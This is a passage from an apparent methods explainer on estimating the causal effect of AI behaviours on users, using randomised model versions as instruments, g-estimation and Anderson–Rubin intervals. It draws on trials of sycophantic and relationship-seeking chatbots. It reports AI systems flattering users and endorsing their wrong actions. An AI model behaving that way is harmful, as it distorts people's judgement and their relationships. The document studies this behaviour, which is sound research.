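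Only the analyst who gets both the chances and m(L) wrong arrives at 30. If the chances are correct, the weights cancel within each group of users, so subtracting the same number from everyone in a group doesn't change the result. If m(L) is correct, the second bracket averages zero in every group at the true ψ, so the weighted sum is zero even with the wrong weights.

A company that randomises its own users knows their chances of getting each version because it set them. Vansteelandt and Didelez find g-estimation especially attractive here, since the estimate is then safe from mistakes in m(L), and they note that typical two-stage methods don't use this knowledge. Two-stage least squares is doubly robust in a narrower sense. If its outcome model is wrong, it remains consistent only when the chance of getting each version is a linear function of the covariates. This always holds for a single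 yes-or-no covariate such as subscription status, but it could easily fail for age.

The blip function can also include covariates. If agreement may affect paying and free users differently, the researcher can replace ψ with ψ₁ + ψ₂L, where L is 1 for paying users. The method then needs two equations to find the two unknowns, in effect comparing versions separately among free users and among paying users. *Data-adaptive doubly robust instrumental variable methods for treatment effect heterogeneity* (2018) warns that when effects vary with covariates, two-stage least squares depends on a correct outcome model.

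The first stage may also vary with covariates. For example, a version might agree 20 points more often with people who are new to chatbots and 20 points less often with experienced users. If there are equal numbers of both, the average first stage is zero and the simple ratio is useless, even though the version changes everybody's dose. G-estimation can handle this by using the weight E(A | L, Z) − E(A | L), the shift in dose that a version produces for users of a given kind. New users who got this version then have a positive weight and experienced users who got it have a negative one, so the two comparisons reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Two-stage least squares can do the same if the analyst lets the first stage differ between the two kinds of user.

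A doubly robust estimator can be right in large samples and still be imprecise. In Vansteelandt and Didelez's simulations, the doubly robust estimator that is most precise in theory beat two-stage least squares when its models of the dose and the outcome were correct, but did much worse when they were wrong. Vansteelandt and Didelez developed adaptive versions to reduce this problem. For a simple randomised comparison with a constant effect, adding covariates to two-stage least squares seems fairly safe, since they prove that it almost always improves precision in large samples.

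### Confidence intervals by testing each candidate

An estimate of 10 could be partly due to chance. To find the range of effects compatible with the data, a researcher can again try different values of ψ. For each value, they calculate H(ψ) for every user and test whether its average differs between the two versions. The 95 percent confidence interval consists of all the values that the test does not reject at the 5 percent level. Slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER, 2020) call this procedure test inversion.

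The tests use 2,000 users, 500 in each of the four original groups. A candidate passes if the difference is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

| Candidate ψ | Difference in average H(ψ) | Standard error | Difference / standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 4.1 | Rejected |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 2.1 | Rejected |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 1.7 | Kept |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.0 | Kept |
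| 14 | −0.8 | 0.43 | −1.9 | Kept |
| 15 | −1.0 | 0.42 | −2.4 | Rejected |
| 60 | −10.0 | 0.22 | −45 | Rejected |

A finer search gives an interval from 5.4 to 14.2. The first row of the table is a test of the assignment effect, because subtracting zero leaves the outcomes unchanged. The interval therefore contains zero exactly when the assignment effect is not statistically significant.

Economists call this the Anderson–Rubin test, after the statisticians who published it in 1949. H(ψ) is the outcome minus a candidate effect times the dose, and the online textbook chapter *Inference* describes the test as checking whether the instrument explains variation in that quantity.

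The usual alternative is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the 2,000 users this gives 5.6 to 14.4, so the choice of interval hardly matters here. It matters a great deal when the instrument is weak, meaning that the first stage is small compared with the chance variation in the dose. The usual interval assumes that the estimate is roughly normally distributed, but the estimate is a ratio, and its distribution is far from normal when the denominator could easily be close to zero.

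Suppose the more agreeable version raises the dose by only 0.02 instead of 0.20, and the trial has just 400 users. In a trial this small, the share of assertive users will typically differ between versions by about 5 percentage points by chance. The estimate depends heavily on which version gets the extra assertive users.

| | More assertive users with the more agreeable version | Fewer assertive users with the more agreeable version |
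|---|---|---|
| Difference in average dose | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Difference in average certainty | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Estimate of ψ | 43 | −90 |
| Usual standard error | 22 | 200 |
| Test of ψ = 10 (difference / standard error) | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Both estimates are far from 10, but the standard errors make the first look much more trustworthy. The extra assertive users in its sample raised the average dose as well as certainty, so the first stage seems larger than it is, which makes the standard error smaller. *A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* (2021) finds the same pattern in two-stage least squares generally, with standard errors tending to be too small in the samples where confounding distorts the estimate most. A common rule of thumb calls an instrument strong if its F-statistic, a measure of how clearly it predicts the dose, is at least 10. The guide reports that the problem can persist even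 when F is in the thousands, and recommends robust tests such as Anderson–Rubin even with strong instruments.

The bottom row of the table shows why that test is safer. When the researcher tests the true value, H(10) differs between versions by 1 point in one sample and −1 point in the other, with a standard error of 1 point in both, so the test does not reject the true value in either sample. The test relies on the assignment effect being equal to ψ times the first stage, and it never divides by the first stage. The NBER slides point out that this equality holds however weak the instrument is, even when the first stage is zero.

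A valid interval may be uninformative. If the version raised the dose by only 0.005, the test with 2,000 users would reject only the candidates between about 74 and 243, so there would be no finite interval. The usual formula would give −165 to 185, which is wide but still wrongly suggests that the data rule out large effects. *Confidence Sets Based on Inverting Anderson-Rubin Tests* notes that any test with correct coverage can produce unbounded intervals when instruments are weak, and that the length of a bounded interval can be very misleading. For example, with several instruments, an interval may be short because the instruments imply conflicting effects and the test rejects nearly every candidate.

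For a single instrument and a single dose, the Anderson–Rubin test remains the standard choice, and *An Empirical Comparison of Weak-IV-Robust Procedures in Just-Identified Models* (2025) describes it as uniformly valid under weak instruments. Vestre (2026), in *Inference on the TSLS Estimand with Weak Instruments and Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, says that no valid procedure existed for cases where there are more instruments than doses and people respond differently to the dose, and proposes a new test statistic for them.

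### Three costs of using an instrument

According to Vansteelandt and Joffe, instrumental analyses depend more on a correct model of the effect, are less precise, and have larger bias in small samples than analyses that assume ignorability.

The estimate depends on the model because an instrument with two values, here the two versions, provides only one equation, which is enough to solve for one unknown. Under ignorability and with enough data, a researcher could instead compare average outcomes at every dose and see the shape of the effect without assuming a formula. In the four-group example, an effect that grows with the square of the dose fits the averages for the two versions exactly, as the straight line does, but it puts the effect of a 0.80 dose at 5.3 points instead of 8.

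The instrumental form is less precise because it uses only the variation in dose that the instrument causes. In the example, half of the variance in the dose comes from the version and half from assertiveness. If assertiveness affected the dose but not certainty, both forms of g-estimation would be valid, and the instrumental form would need twice as many users for the same precision. If the version also changed the dose by only 0.02 instead of 0.20, the instrumental form would need about 100 times as many.

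The small-sample bias arises because randomisation balances assertiveness only on average. Any one trial still has some imbalance, which affects both the dose and the outcome and so causes confounding on a small scale. With a first stage of 0.20, a surplus of 5 percentage points of assertive users moves the estimate from 10 to about 15. With a first stage of 0.02, the same surplus moves the estimate to 43. Larger trials reduce the imbalance and therefore the bias.

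Bias from a flawed instrument doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and a small first stage magnifies it too. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with a study of two classes of painkiller that used doctors' prescribing preferences as the instrument. The first stage was 0.228, so dividing by it multiplied any error in the assignment effect by about 4.4. The instrumental estimate was 1.81 fewer cases of gastrointestinal bleeding per 100 patients with the newer class. An earlier randomised trial had found 0.47 fewer, and the study's unadjusted comparison gave 0.10 more. The unadjusted figure has the wrong sign but is closer to the trial result than the instrumental estimate. Hernán and Robins suspect that doctors who prescribed the newer drugs also tended to prescribe stomach-protecting medicines, though they allow that chance or differences in patients' ages could explain the gap.

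### Software

The R package ivtools performs g-estimation with an instrument. Its latest version, which Sjolander, Dahlqwist and Martinussen (2020) released in February 2020, also computes two-stage estimates and bounds. Sjolander and Martinussen surveyed the alternatives for their 2019 article and found four R packages for two-stage least squares in linear models, but none for g-estimation or two-stage estimation in nonlinear models. They suspect that this lack of software largely explains why applied researchers kept using two-stage least squares.

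With the four-group data in a table called d, the estimate takes two lines:

```
fitZ <- glm(Z ~ 1, data = d)
ivglm(estmethod = "g", X = "A", Y = "Y", fitZ.L = fitZ, data = d, link = "identity")
```

The first line models the chance of getting each version, which here is the same for everyone. If that chance depends on a covariate L, the first line becomes `glm(Z ~ L, family = "binomial", data = d)`. According to RDocumentation's *ivglm* manual page, adding `formula = ~L` to the second line lets the effect of the dose vary with L, and changing `link` to "logit" handles yes-or-no outcomes but also requires a model of the outcome. The `clusterid` option corrects the standard errors when observations come in groups, such as several ratings from one user.

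The standard errors in ivtools are of the usual kind, so they are unreliable with a weak instrument. In Stata, a commercial statistics program, the command `estat weakrobust` computes Anderson–Rubin tests after an instrumental regression. It can also construct the matching confidence interval when there is a single confounded dose, as TStat's *Inference Robust to Weak Instruments in Instrumental-Variables Regression* explains. R users can run the search themselves:

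```
candidates <- seq(-20, 40, by = 0.1)
p <- sapply(candidates, function(psi)
  summary(lm(I(Y - psi * A) ~ Z, data = d))$coefficients["Z", 4])
range(candidates[p > 0.05])
```

If the smallest or largest surviving candidate lies at the edge of the search range, either the range is too narrow or the interval has no limit on that side.

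## Turning an AI behaviour into a measured dose

The instrumental estimate depends on how researchers define and score the dose. In the four-group example, a first stage of 0.20 gave an effect of 10. If the same change measured 0.40 under another definition of agreement, the effect would be 5. Both figures can be right, but readers need the definition to interpret either one.

### What to count, and for how long

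The running example gives each reply a yes or no for agreement, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments. They listed 201 considerations that bear on the decisions in their 30 tasks, and a language model marked which ones the chatbot raised. On average, 61.9 percent of the considerations raised by the ordinary chatbot supported the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77.3 percent for the more sycophantic one. The model also rated agreement and flattery on nine-point scales. Of the three measures, the share of supporting arguments best predicted how far participants' choices converged and flattery predicted it worst, which is a good reason to count arguments when the outcome is a decision.

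Researchers can score either the conversations people had or the AI's replies to a fixed set of messages, which users can't influence. In first replies to standard opening messages, the ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it suited the user's leaning, and the sycophantic one was 66 points more likely. Over whole conversations, the figures were 29 and 59. The two versions differ by 43 points on the fixed messages and 30 in the conversations, so dividing by 43 instead of 30 makes the estimated effect per point about 30 percent smaller. Fixed messages are useful for checking that two versions differ, but the first stage should use scores from the conversations people had.

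Reply length is easier to score because a computer can count words exactly. Words are a safer unit than tokens because different models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. It is harder to choose between the average number of words per message and the total per conversation. In the same experiment, the chatbot wrote about 160 words per conversation in four or five messages, or roughly 35 words per message. A user who asked twice as many questions might get 320 words at the same average length. The average seems right for studying whether people understand an answer, and the total for studying how much of their time the chatbot takes.

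Agreement can also be measured as a rate or a count. If two users both have an agreement rate of 80 percent, one may have received 40 agreeing replies and the other 400. If an agreeable version also makes people use the chatbot twice as much, the rate will not reflect the extra use.

The time window has to suit the outcome. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants got emotional support from the sycophantic AI immediately, but satisfaction with real-world interactions was lower over three weeks. Parikh and colleagues compare short AI experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal.

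If the dose is a total, the window must also cover the whole period in which the instrument changed it. Suppose a version adds five agreeing replies a week for four weeks, and certainty ends 2 points higher. Dividing 2 points by 20 extra replies gives 0.1 points per reply. A researcher with transcripts from only the last week would count five extra replies and get 0.4. The window matters less for an average, because a version that raises the agreement rate equally every week shows the same shift in any week.

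### Separating deserved from undeserved agreement

Sometimes the AI agrees because the user is right. Suppose a user makes 100 claims, of which 60 are correct. The less agreeable version agrees with only those 60, and the more agreeable version also agrees with 20 of the 40 incorrect claims. The agreement rate rises from 60 to 80 percent, and all of the added agreement is undeserved. ψ here is the effect of undeserved agreement, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if users were right more often. The size of the dose also depends on the denominator, since the increase is 20 points as a share of all claims but 50 points as a share of incorrect ones.

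For factual questions, researchers can supply the answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gave a language-model judge both the correct and the incorrect answer to each question. Many personal decisions have no known correct answer, but Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison doesn't need one. The merits of an argument don't depend on which way the user leans, so if the chatbot raises an argument more often with users who already favour the side it supports, the difference is a response to their leaning. This comparison requires many conversations about the same decision, and it produces a score for the chatbot version rather than for each user.

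Scoring emotional conversations also requires distinguishing between acknowledging that someone is hurt and endorsing what they did. *FIGS* (2026) scores sycophancy separately from "calibrated validation", which means giving people the acknowledgement their situation calls for. For part of the validation score, the judge ignores the warm words in a reply and checks whether the rest still addresses the person who wrote in.

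Some questions also need long answers. Comparing versions on the same questions distinguishes a wordy model from a user who asks complicated questions.

### Choosing the reference dose

With a linear blip function, the choice of reference dose doesn't change ψ, but it does change the reported effect. If each ten-percentage-point rise in agreement adds 2 points of certainty, an agreement rate of 80 percent adds 16 points relative to zero agreement, 6 relative to 50 percent and 3.6 relative to a default model that agrees 62 percent of the time. The 16-point figure is a comparison with a chatbot that rejects everything the user says, including what is true. It also depends on the effect staying linear far below any dose in the data.

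A named level, such as the default model's rate on a given date, is usually more useful, but it shouldn't be treated as neutral. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants rated an "objective" assistant 0.78 points lower on respect than the ordinary one, on a five-point scale. The gaps between the objective assistant and two deliberately sycophantic ones were about the same, at 0.71 and 0.81. The paper suggests this may be partly because the ordinary assistant was already sycophantic.

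Ben Tappin argues more broadly in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the choice of comparison can change the sign of a measured effect as well as its size. Tappin discusses experiments published in *Science* in which people talked about a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI were more likely to think they were in the right and less likely to think they should apologise. But in one experiment the researchers had told the non-sycophantic AI to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without an AI, many people would have talked to a spouse or friend, who might well have taken their side.

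Conlon and Schwardmann's results depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. The more sycophantic chatbot left participants who leaned in opposite directions 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary chatbot did. It left them 0.03 standard deviations closer together than having no chatbot did, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An agreement rate can't express the second comparison, because someone who never uses the chatbot has no rate. So we can use ψ to compare a rate of 80 percent with one of 62 percent, but not to tell whether Maria would have been better off talking to her sister. Finding that out would require an experiment in which some people do whatever the chatbot replaces.

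### One dose covers many different replies

An agreement rate gives equal weight to agreement about spelling and agreement about a family quarrel, so the estimated effect depends on which conversations a version adds agreement to. Suppose ten extra percentage points of agreement raise certainty by 4 points when the added agreement is about family quarrels and have no effect when it is about spelling. The estimate per ten percentage points is then 4 points for a version that adds agreement only about quarrels, 0 for one that adds it only about spelling, and 2 for one that adds it equally to both. Each estimate is correct for the agreement that version added, so there is no single effect of agreement.

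Epidemiologists have long argued about the same problem with body mass index. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who called the outcome a person would have at an index of 20 "too vague a concept", since people can reach 20 in different ways, such as exercise or liposuction, that may affect mortality differently. The article objects that this reasoning would stop researchers from treating obesity as a cause at all.

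*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* explains that the case that weight itself matters becomes stronger if several interventions reduce weight through different mechanisms and improve health by similar amounts. AI researchers could likewise use several different prompts to raise agreement and see whether the estimates match.

Treating the complete text as the dose would remove the ambiguity, but almost every text occurs only once, so there would be nothing to compare. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, add that knowing the effect of a complete text would be of little use. Their example is an instructor who wants a course description that attracts students. No university would give every course the same description, so she needs to know which features help.

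### The effect of a small shift in style

Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024), in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*, offer one answer. They study people who edit a language model's text over several rounds, and they ask how the outcome would change if every edit moved slightly further towards some style, such as formality. Let f be the style score of the edits. Their incremental stylistic effect is

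ISE = [E(Y at f + δ) − E(Y at f)] / δ, as δ approaches zero.

One score can cover many texts, so "Y at f" means the average outcome over all the edits with score f, weighted by how often people make them in that context.

In Zhang and colleagues' work the treatment is what the human writes, but the same idea applies to an AI's replies. The question would be how certainty would change if each reply were slightly more agreeable than it is now, in the ways that replies in that context are usually agreeable. This compares against current behaviour, so nobody has to imagine a reply with zero agreement. If the effect is linear and an instrument adds agreement in that usual mix of ways, this is the same quantity as ψ.

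The estimation method differs, however, and requires the recorded conversation to include every confounder and every level of style to be possible in every context. Zhang and colleagues call their procedure G-estimation, but it predicts outcomes and averages them over possible conversations, which epidemiologists call the g-formula. They tested it on three datasets, using ChatGPT to write the alternative texts and label the outcomes. On the co-writing data, adjusting for confounding and reducing the text to a style score cut the mean squared error on the alternative texts from 0.35 to 0.22. On the other two datasets, adjusting for confounding without the style score barely helped.

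Later work doesn't require a tiny shift or a style chosen in advance. Wibisono and Wang search for the feature with the largest effect. Switching a feature on makes texts that display it more common but doesn't dictate a particular text. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, estimate the effects of features in sequence. They reanalysed an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong and found that an argument's effect depended on where in the text it appeared. If the same is true of chats, agreement in the first reply and agreement in the last are different treatments, even though they count equally towards the agreement rate.

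Nakamura and Imai also advise defining a treatment broadly enough to include whatever must change with it. Agreeing instead of disagreeing necessarily changes a reply's content, so that content is part of the dose. Warmth is a separate feature because a reply can agree without being warmer. In practice, it is difficult to change agreement without also changing warmth. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to strengthen a chosen feature and warn that this is rarely "surgical". They measure how strongly the feature appears in the finished text instead of assuming that it matches the setting they chose. An experiment on agreement should likewise measure the agreement in each reply and treat that as the dose, with the instruction to agree more as the instrument.

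### How well language models score sycophancy

Scoring every reply by hand is too expensive for most large studies, so researchers have a language model score the replies and check a sample of its scores against human labels. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of how models use stored memories of a user, reports one such check. The table compares this check with three others.

| Study | Agreement between judge and humans | Agreement between humans |
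|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, advice on conflicts | 81.5% | 75.2% |
| *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, factual answers | 90.2% and 86.0% with two raters | 95.7% |
| *FIGS*, sycophancy in whole conversations | weighted kappa 0.75, or 0.63 on held-out data | weighted kappa 0.60 |
| *PersistBench*, replies that use memories | 54% exact, 78% for yes or no | not given |

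Kappa measures agreement, correcting for chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The judge does best when it has an answer key. Jain and colleagues' judge appears to beat the humans, but its score is for agreement with the majority view of three people, which is easier to match than one person's view.

The choice of human raters also matters. In Jain and colleagues' check, the raters were the study's own authors, as they were in the check on factual answers. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups of people. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with experts' ratings, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with crowdworkers' ratings. The comparison didn't cover sycophancy, but a sycophancy judge that matches researchers might similarly fail to match what ordinary users notice.

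Language models may also exaggerate differences between versions. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people rated conversations with a flattering or a challenging chatbot on a five-point scale. The two chatbots' ratings differed by 1.39 points in one sample of people and 1.02 in another, but by 2.04 to 2.39 when three language models did the rating. For enthusiasm, the difference was about 0.4 points in people's ratings and about 2 in the models'. A general impression of sycophancy may have influenced the models' ratings on every item, though people rated only a small selection of the 838 conversations that the models scored. Using the models' scores would roughly double a study's first stage, and so roughly halve its estimated effect per point.

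The opposite problem arises when scores reach the top of the scale. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), three deliberately sycophantic styles all reached the top of a judge's scale on three of several dimensions, and only the flattery scores clearly separated them. A trial that used such a judge to compare two very agreeable versions of an AI could record almost no shift in dose.

Judge models can also become unavailable. Conlon and Schwardmann had to switch from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 to score the models they added after April 2026. A study that changes judges midway should also rescore the earlier conversations with the new judge, or a difference between the judges may look like a change in the AI's behaviour.

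### What scoring errors do to the estimate

Random error in measuring the dose biases ordinary regression, but in large samples it does not bias the instrumental estimate. In the four-group example, if assertiveness affected the dose but not certainty, both methods would give the correct effect of 10. Random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.10 would increase the variance of the dose from 0.02 to 0.03 without adding real differences between users, so the regression slope would fall to 10 × 0.02 / 0.03 = 6.7. The errors would cancel within each version, so the average doses would stay at 0.50 and 0.70 and the instrumental estimate would still be 2 / 0.20 = 10.

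This result is familiar in Mendelian randomisation, which uses genetic variants as instruments. *Sensitivity Analyses for Robust Causal Inference from Mendelian Randomization Analyses* states it for errors that average zero and don't depend on anything else. Such errors can still contribute to weak-instrument bias, according to *A framework for assessing selection and misclassification bias in mendelian randomisation studies*.

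An error in measuring the dose biases the estimate if it differs between the two arms of a trial, whereas an equal error in both arms cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. If the judge scores the warmer tone of the agreeable version as agreement, it may give that version an average dose of 0.75 instead of 0.70. The first stage then rises from 0.20 to 0.25, and the estimate falls from 10 to 2 / 0.25 = 8. If the judge records a shift of only 0.16, the estimate rises to 12.5.

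A judge that scores replies yes or no will usually get the shift wrong, even if it treats both versions alike. The accuracy figures in *PersistBench* imply that its judge flagged 25 of the 31 replies that humans considered sycophantic (81 percent) and 5 of the 19 they considered acceptable (26 percent). The chance of a flag therefore rises by only 54 percentage points when a reply changes from acceptable to sycophantic. With that judge, a true shift of 0.20 would appear as 0.11, and an effect of 10 would appear as about 18.

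Researchers can correct for the judge's errors by having people label a random sample of replies from each version. The labels show how often the judge errs on each version, and the corrected rates of the behaviour give the first stage. Fifty labels would be too few for a precise correction.

If the assignment effect is zero, the estimate is zero no matter how badly the judge scores the dose, as long as the scores shift with assignment. Scoring errors therefore threaten the estimated size of an effect much more than the conclusion that an effect exists.

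## Random assignment to an AI version as the instrument

The dose is a feature of the actual conversation, such as how rude the AI was. Once researchers can score it, they can use random assignment to a version of the AI as the instrument, as Fresh and Shin propose. The versions might differ in their opening message, their standing instructions or the model's internal settings.

Three of their four conditions match those of Hernán and Robins. The fourth, monotonicity, requires that the version never raise the dose for some people and lower it for others. It replaces the assumption that the dose has the same effect whichever version a person gets. The estimate then applies to the people whose conversations the version changes. In Fresh and Shin's example, these are people like the internet troll, not people like the therapist.

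Monotonicity can easily fail in a conversation, because people react to the same behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose the more agreeable version raises the agreement rate by 0.30 for 80 percent of users but lowers it by 0.20 for the rest, perhaps because they respond to flattery by testing the chatbot with sillier claims. Suppose also that going from no agreement to complete agreement adds 10 points of certainty in the larger group and 30 in the smaller one. The first stage is 0.80 × 0.30 − 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.20, and the assignment effect is 0.80 × 0.30 × 10 − 0.20 × 0.20 × 30 = 1.2 points. Dividing the assignment effect by the first stage gives 6 points, which is lower than the effect in either group.

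Fresh and Shin define their effect for people who would have one chosen dose under one version and a different chosen dose under the other. This works for a yes-or-no feature, but with an agreement rate, hardly anyone will have exactly the chosen pair of doses. Researchers therefore need a formula that covers all the pairs, such as the blip function.

Each version must also stay the same throughout the trial. If the company updates the model halfway through, or the model learns from earlier participants, people assigned to the same version no longer receive the same thing.

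Fresh and Shin do not analyse any data, and no study seems to have used g-estimation to measure the effect of an AI behaviour. But several trials have already randomly assigned people to different AI versions and measured them afterwards, which is the expensive part of such a study.

### A trial with five settings of one behaviour

The best candidate for re-analysis is probably the trial Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They studied "relationship-seeking" AI, which jokes, claims to have feelings and life experiences, discloses things about itself and shows a personal interest in the user.

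They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the internal activations of the model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it computes a reply. They trained the vector on pairs of replies so that adding it makes relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. A multiplier, λ, sets the strength, and at λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

Steering is a stronger instrument than written instructions. Each unit of λ raised the model's relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points on a scale from 1 to 10, as rated by a language model. Equivalent steps in written instructions raised the score by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. Because the number of users a trial needs falls with the square of the first stage, a trial that used instructions to GPT-4o would need about nine times as many people as one that used steering.

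Steering is also harder for users to undo than written instructions. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked the AI to change its style midway through a conversation. These requests moved the scores of the models with written instructions by 3.9 to 4.5 points, but moved the steered model's scores by less than 0.25. The test used λ = ±1.5, which is stronger than any setting in the main trials. The unsteered model shifted about as easily as the models with written instructions, so users assigned to λ = 0 probably have much more influence over their own dose than users assigned to the other settings.

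A calibration study then checked that people notice the differences by having 297 participants rate and rank conversations at λ settings from −1.5 to 1.5. Perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with λ, and the replies stayed about equally coherent between −1 and 1. The main trials therefore used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The four-week trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. About 400 people received each intensity. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87 percent returned for a follow-up survey about a month later.

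The main comparison is between the two positive intensities and the two negative ones. The outcomes below are on scales from 0 to 100, except health, which is in standard deviations (SD).

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
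| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

Relationship-seeking AI's lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew over the month at every intensity, and faster at higher ones. Participants' sense of being understood declined. The null health results are quite informative because their 95 percent confidence intervals exclude benefits larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation. In the single-session trial, intensity had no detectable effect on health or on intentions to seek AI companionship a month later.

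Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate relationship-seeking intensity of 0.5 and were lower at 1.

### Scoring the conversations as the dose

All of these are assignment effects. To estimate the effect of the behaviour itself, researchers could use the assigned intensity as the instrument and the transcripts to measure how much of the behaviour each person encountered.

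They would score every AI message with the 1-to-10 scale that Kirk and colleagues already use for test prompts, check a sample of the scores against human ratings, and average the scores for each participant up to the time of the outcome. With A as this average and Y as, say, sadness at the end of the fourth week, the estimating equation is

Σ (λ − average λ) × (Y − ψA) = 0.

Its solution is the slope of the outcome on intensity divided by the slope of the dose on intensity. The following averages are invented, but they have the same peak at 0.5.

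| Assigned intensity | Average dose | Average sadness | H(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.0 | 40 | 34.0 |
| −0.5 | 4.2 | 43 | 34.6 |
| 0 | 5.4 | 47 | 36.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 51 | 37.8 |
| 1 | 7.8 | 48 | 32.4 |

Sadness rises by 4.8 points per unit of λ and the dose by 2.4, so ψ is 2. If each extra point of relationship-seeking added 2 points of sadness at every level, H(2) would have the same average in all five groups, apart from chance. The average rises from 34.0 to 37.8 and then drops to 32.4, so a straight line is wrong here and the analyst should fit a curve. The analyst couldn't detect this in a trial with two versions, because some value of ψ always makes two averages equal.

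We can roughly estimate the effect from the published figures, without the transcripts. The average λ is 0.75 in the relationship-seeking groups and −0.75 in the relationship-avoiding groups, a gap of 1.5. Each unit of λ adds 2.39 points of relationship-seeking, so the dose differs by about 3.6 points. Feeling understood differed by 10.3 points, so each point of relationship-seeking added about 2.9 points to it on average.

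That estimate uses a first stage from test prompts. The gap between settings may have been smaller in live conversation, as it was for Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots. If it narrowed by the same proportion, about 30 percent, the estimate would rise from 2.9 to 4.1. Kirk and colleagues have released their data and code, but a proper first stage requires the full conversations.

Not everything that varied in the study can serve as an instrument. Kirk and colleagues randomised the topic, but talking about one's health instead of UK policy could affect attachment however the AI behaves, so topic belongs among the covariates. Memory belongs there for the same reason. After a month of conversations, 44 percent of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. But the researchers didn't randomise people between the two trials,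 so the groups may have differed from the start, and which trial a person was in can't serve as an instrument for the amount of exposure.

Even the intensity may violate the exclusion restriction. The model's score on tests of sycophancy rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5, so people with a warmer AI probably also got a more sycophantic one. Each person also kept one intensity all month, so separating the effect of the first week's dose from that of the fourth would require randomising people again during the month.

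### The sycophancy experiments

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports the experiments that Tappin criticised for their choice of comparison. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written a Reddit post about a quarrel, and read a reply that either sided with the writer or didn't. Participants didn't know that other Reddit users had judged the real writer to be in the wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply's style was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it.

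In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o in eight rounds of live chat. The model had instructions to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The differences below are on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right, sycophantic minus non-sycophantic | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
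| Imagined quarrel, style varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had received the non-sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received the sycophantic one. Neither the reply's style nor its supposed author significantly affected participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship.

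An instrument would add nothing to the analysis of the imagined quarrels, because participants only read a prepared reply. They could not influence their dose, so the effect of assignment is already the effect of that reply. In the live chat, users could argue with the AI and change what it wrote next, so a re-analysis would need data on how often the AI endorsed each user's actions.

In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) plot the average endorsement rate at each turn for both versions. Each version's overall average would be enough to calculate ψ. Suppose the sycophantic version endorsed the user in 90 percent of its replies and the other version in 10 percent. The effect of going from no endorsement to complete endorsement would be 1.04 / 0.80 = 1.3 points, or 0.13 for every ten percentage points. If the rates were instead 80 and 30 percent, the effect would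 be 2.1 points. To get a confidence interval, the analyst has to calculate H(ψ) for each participant, which requires each person's endorsement rate as well as their answers.

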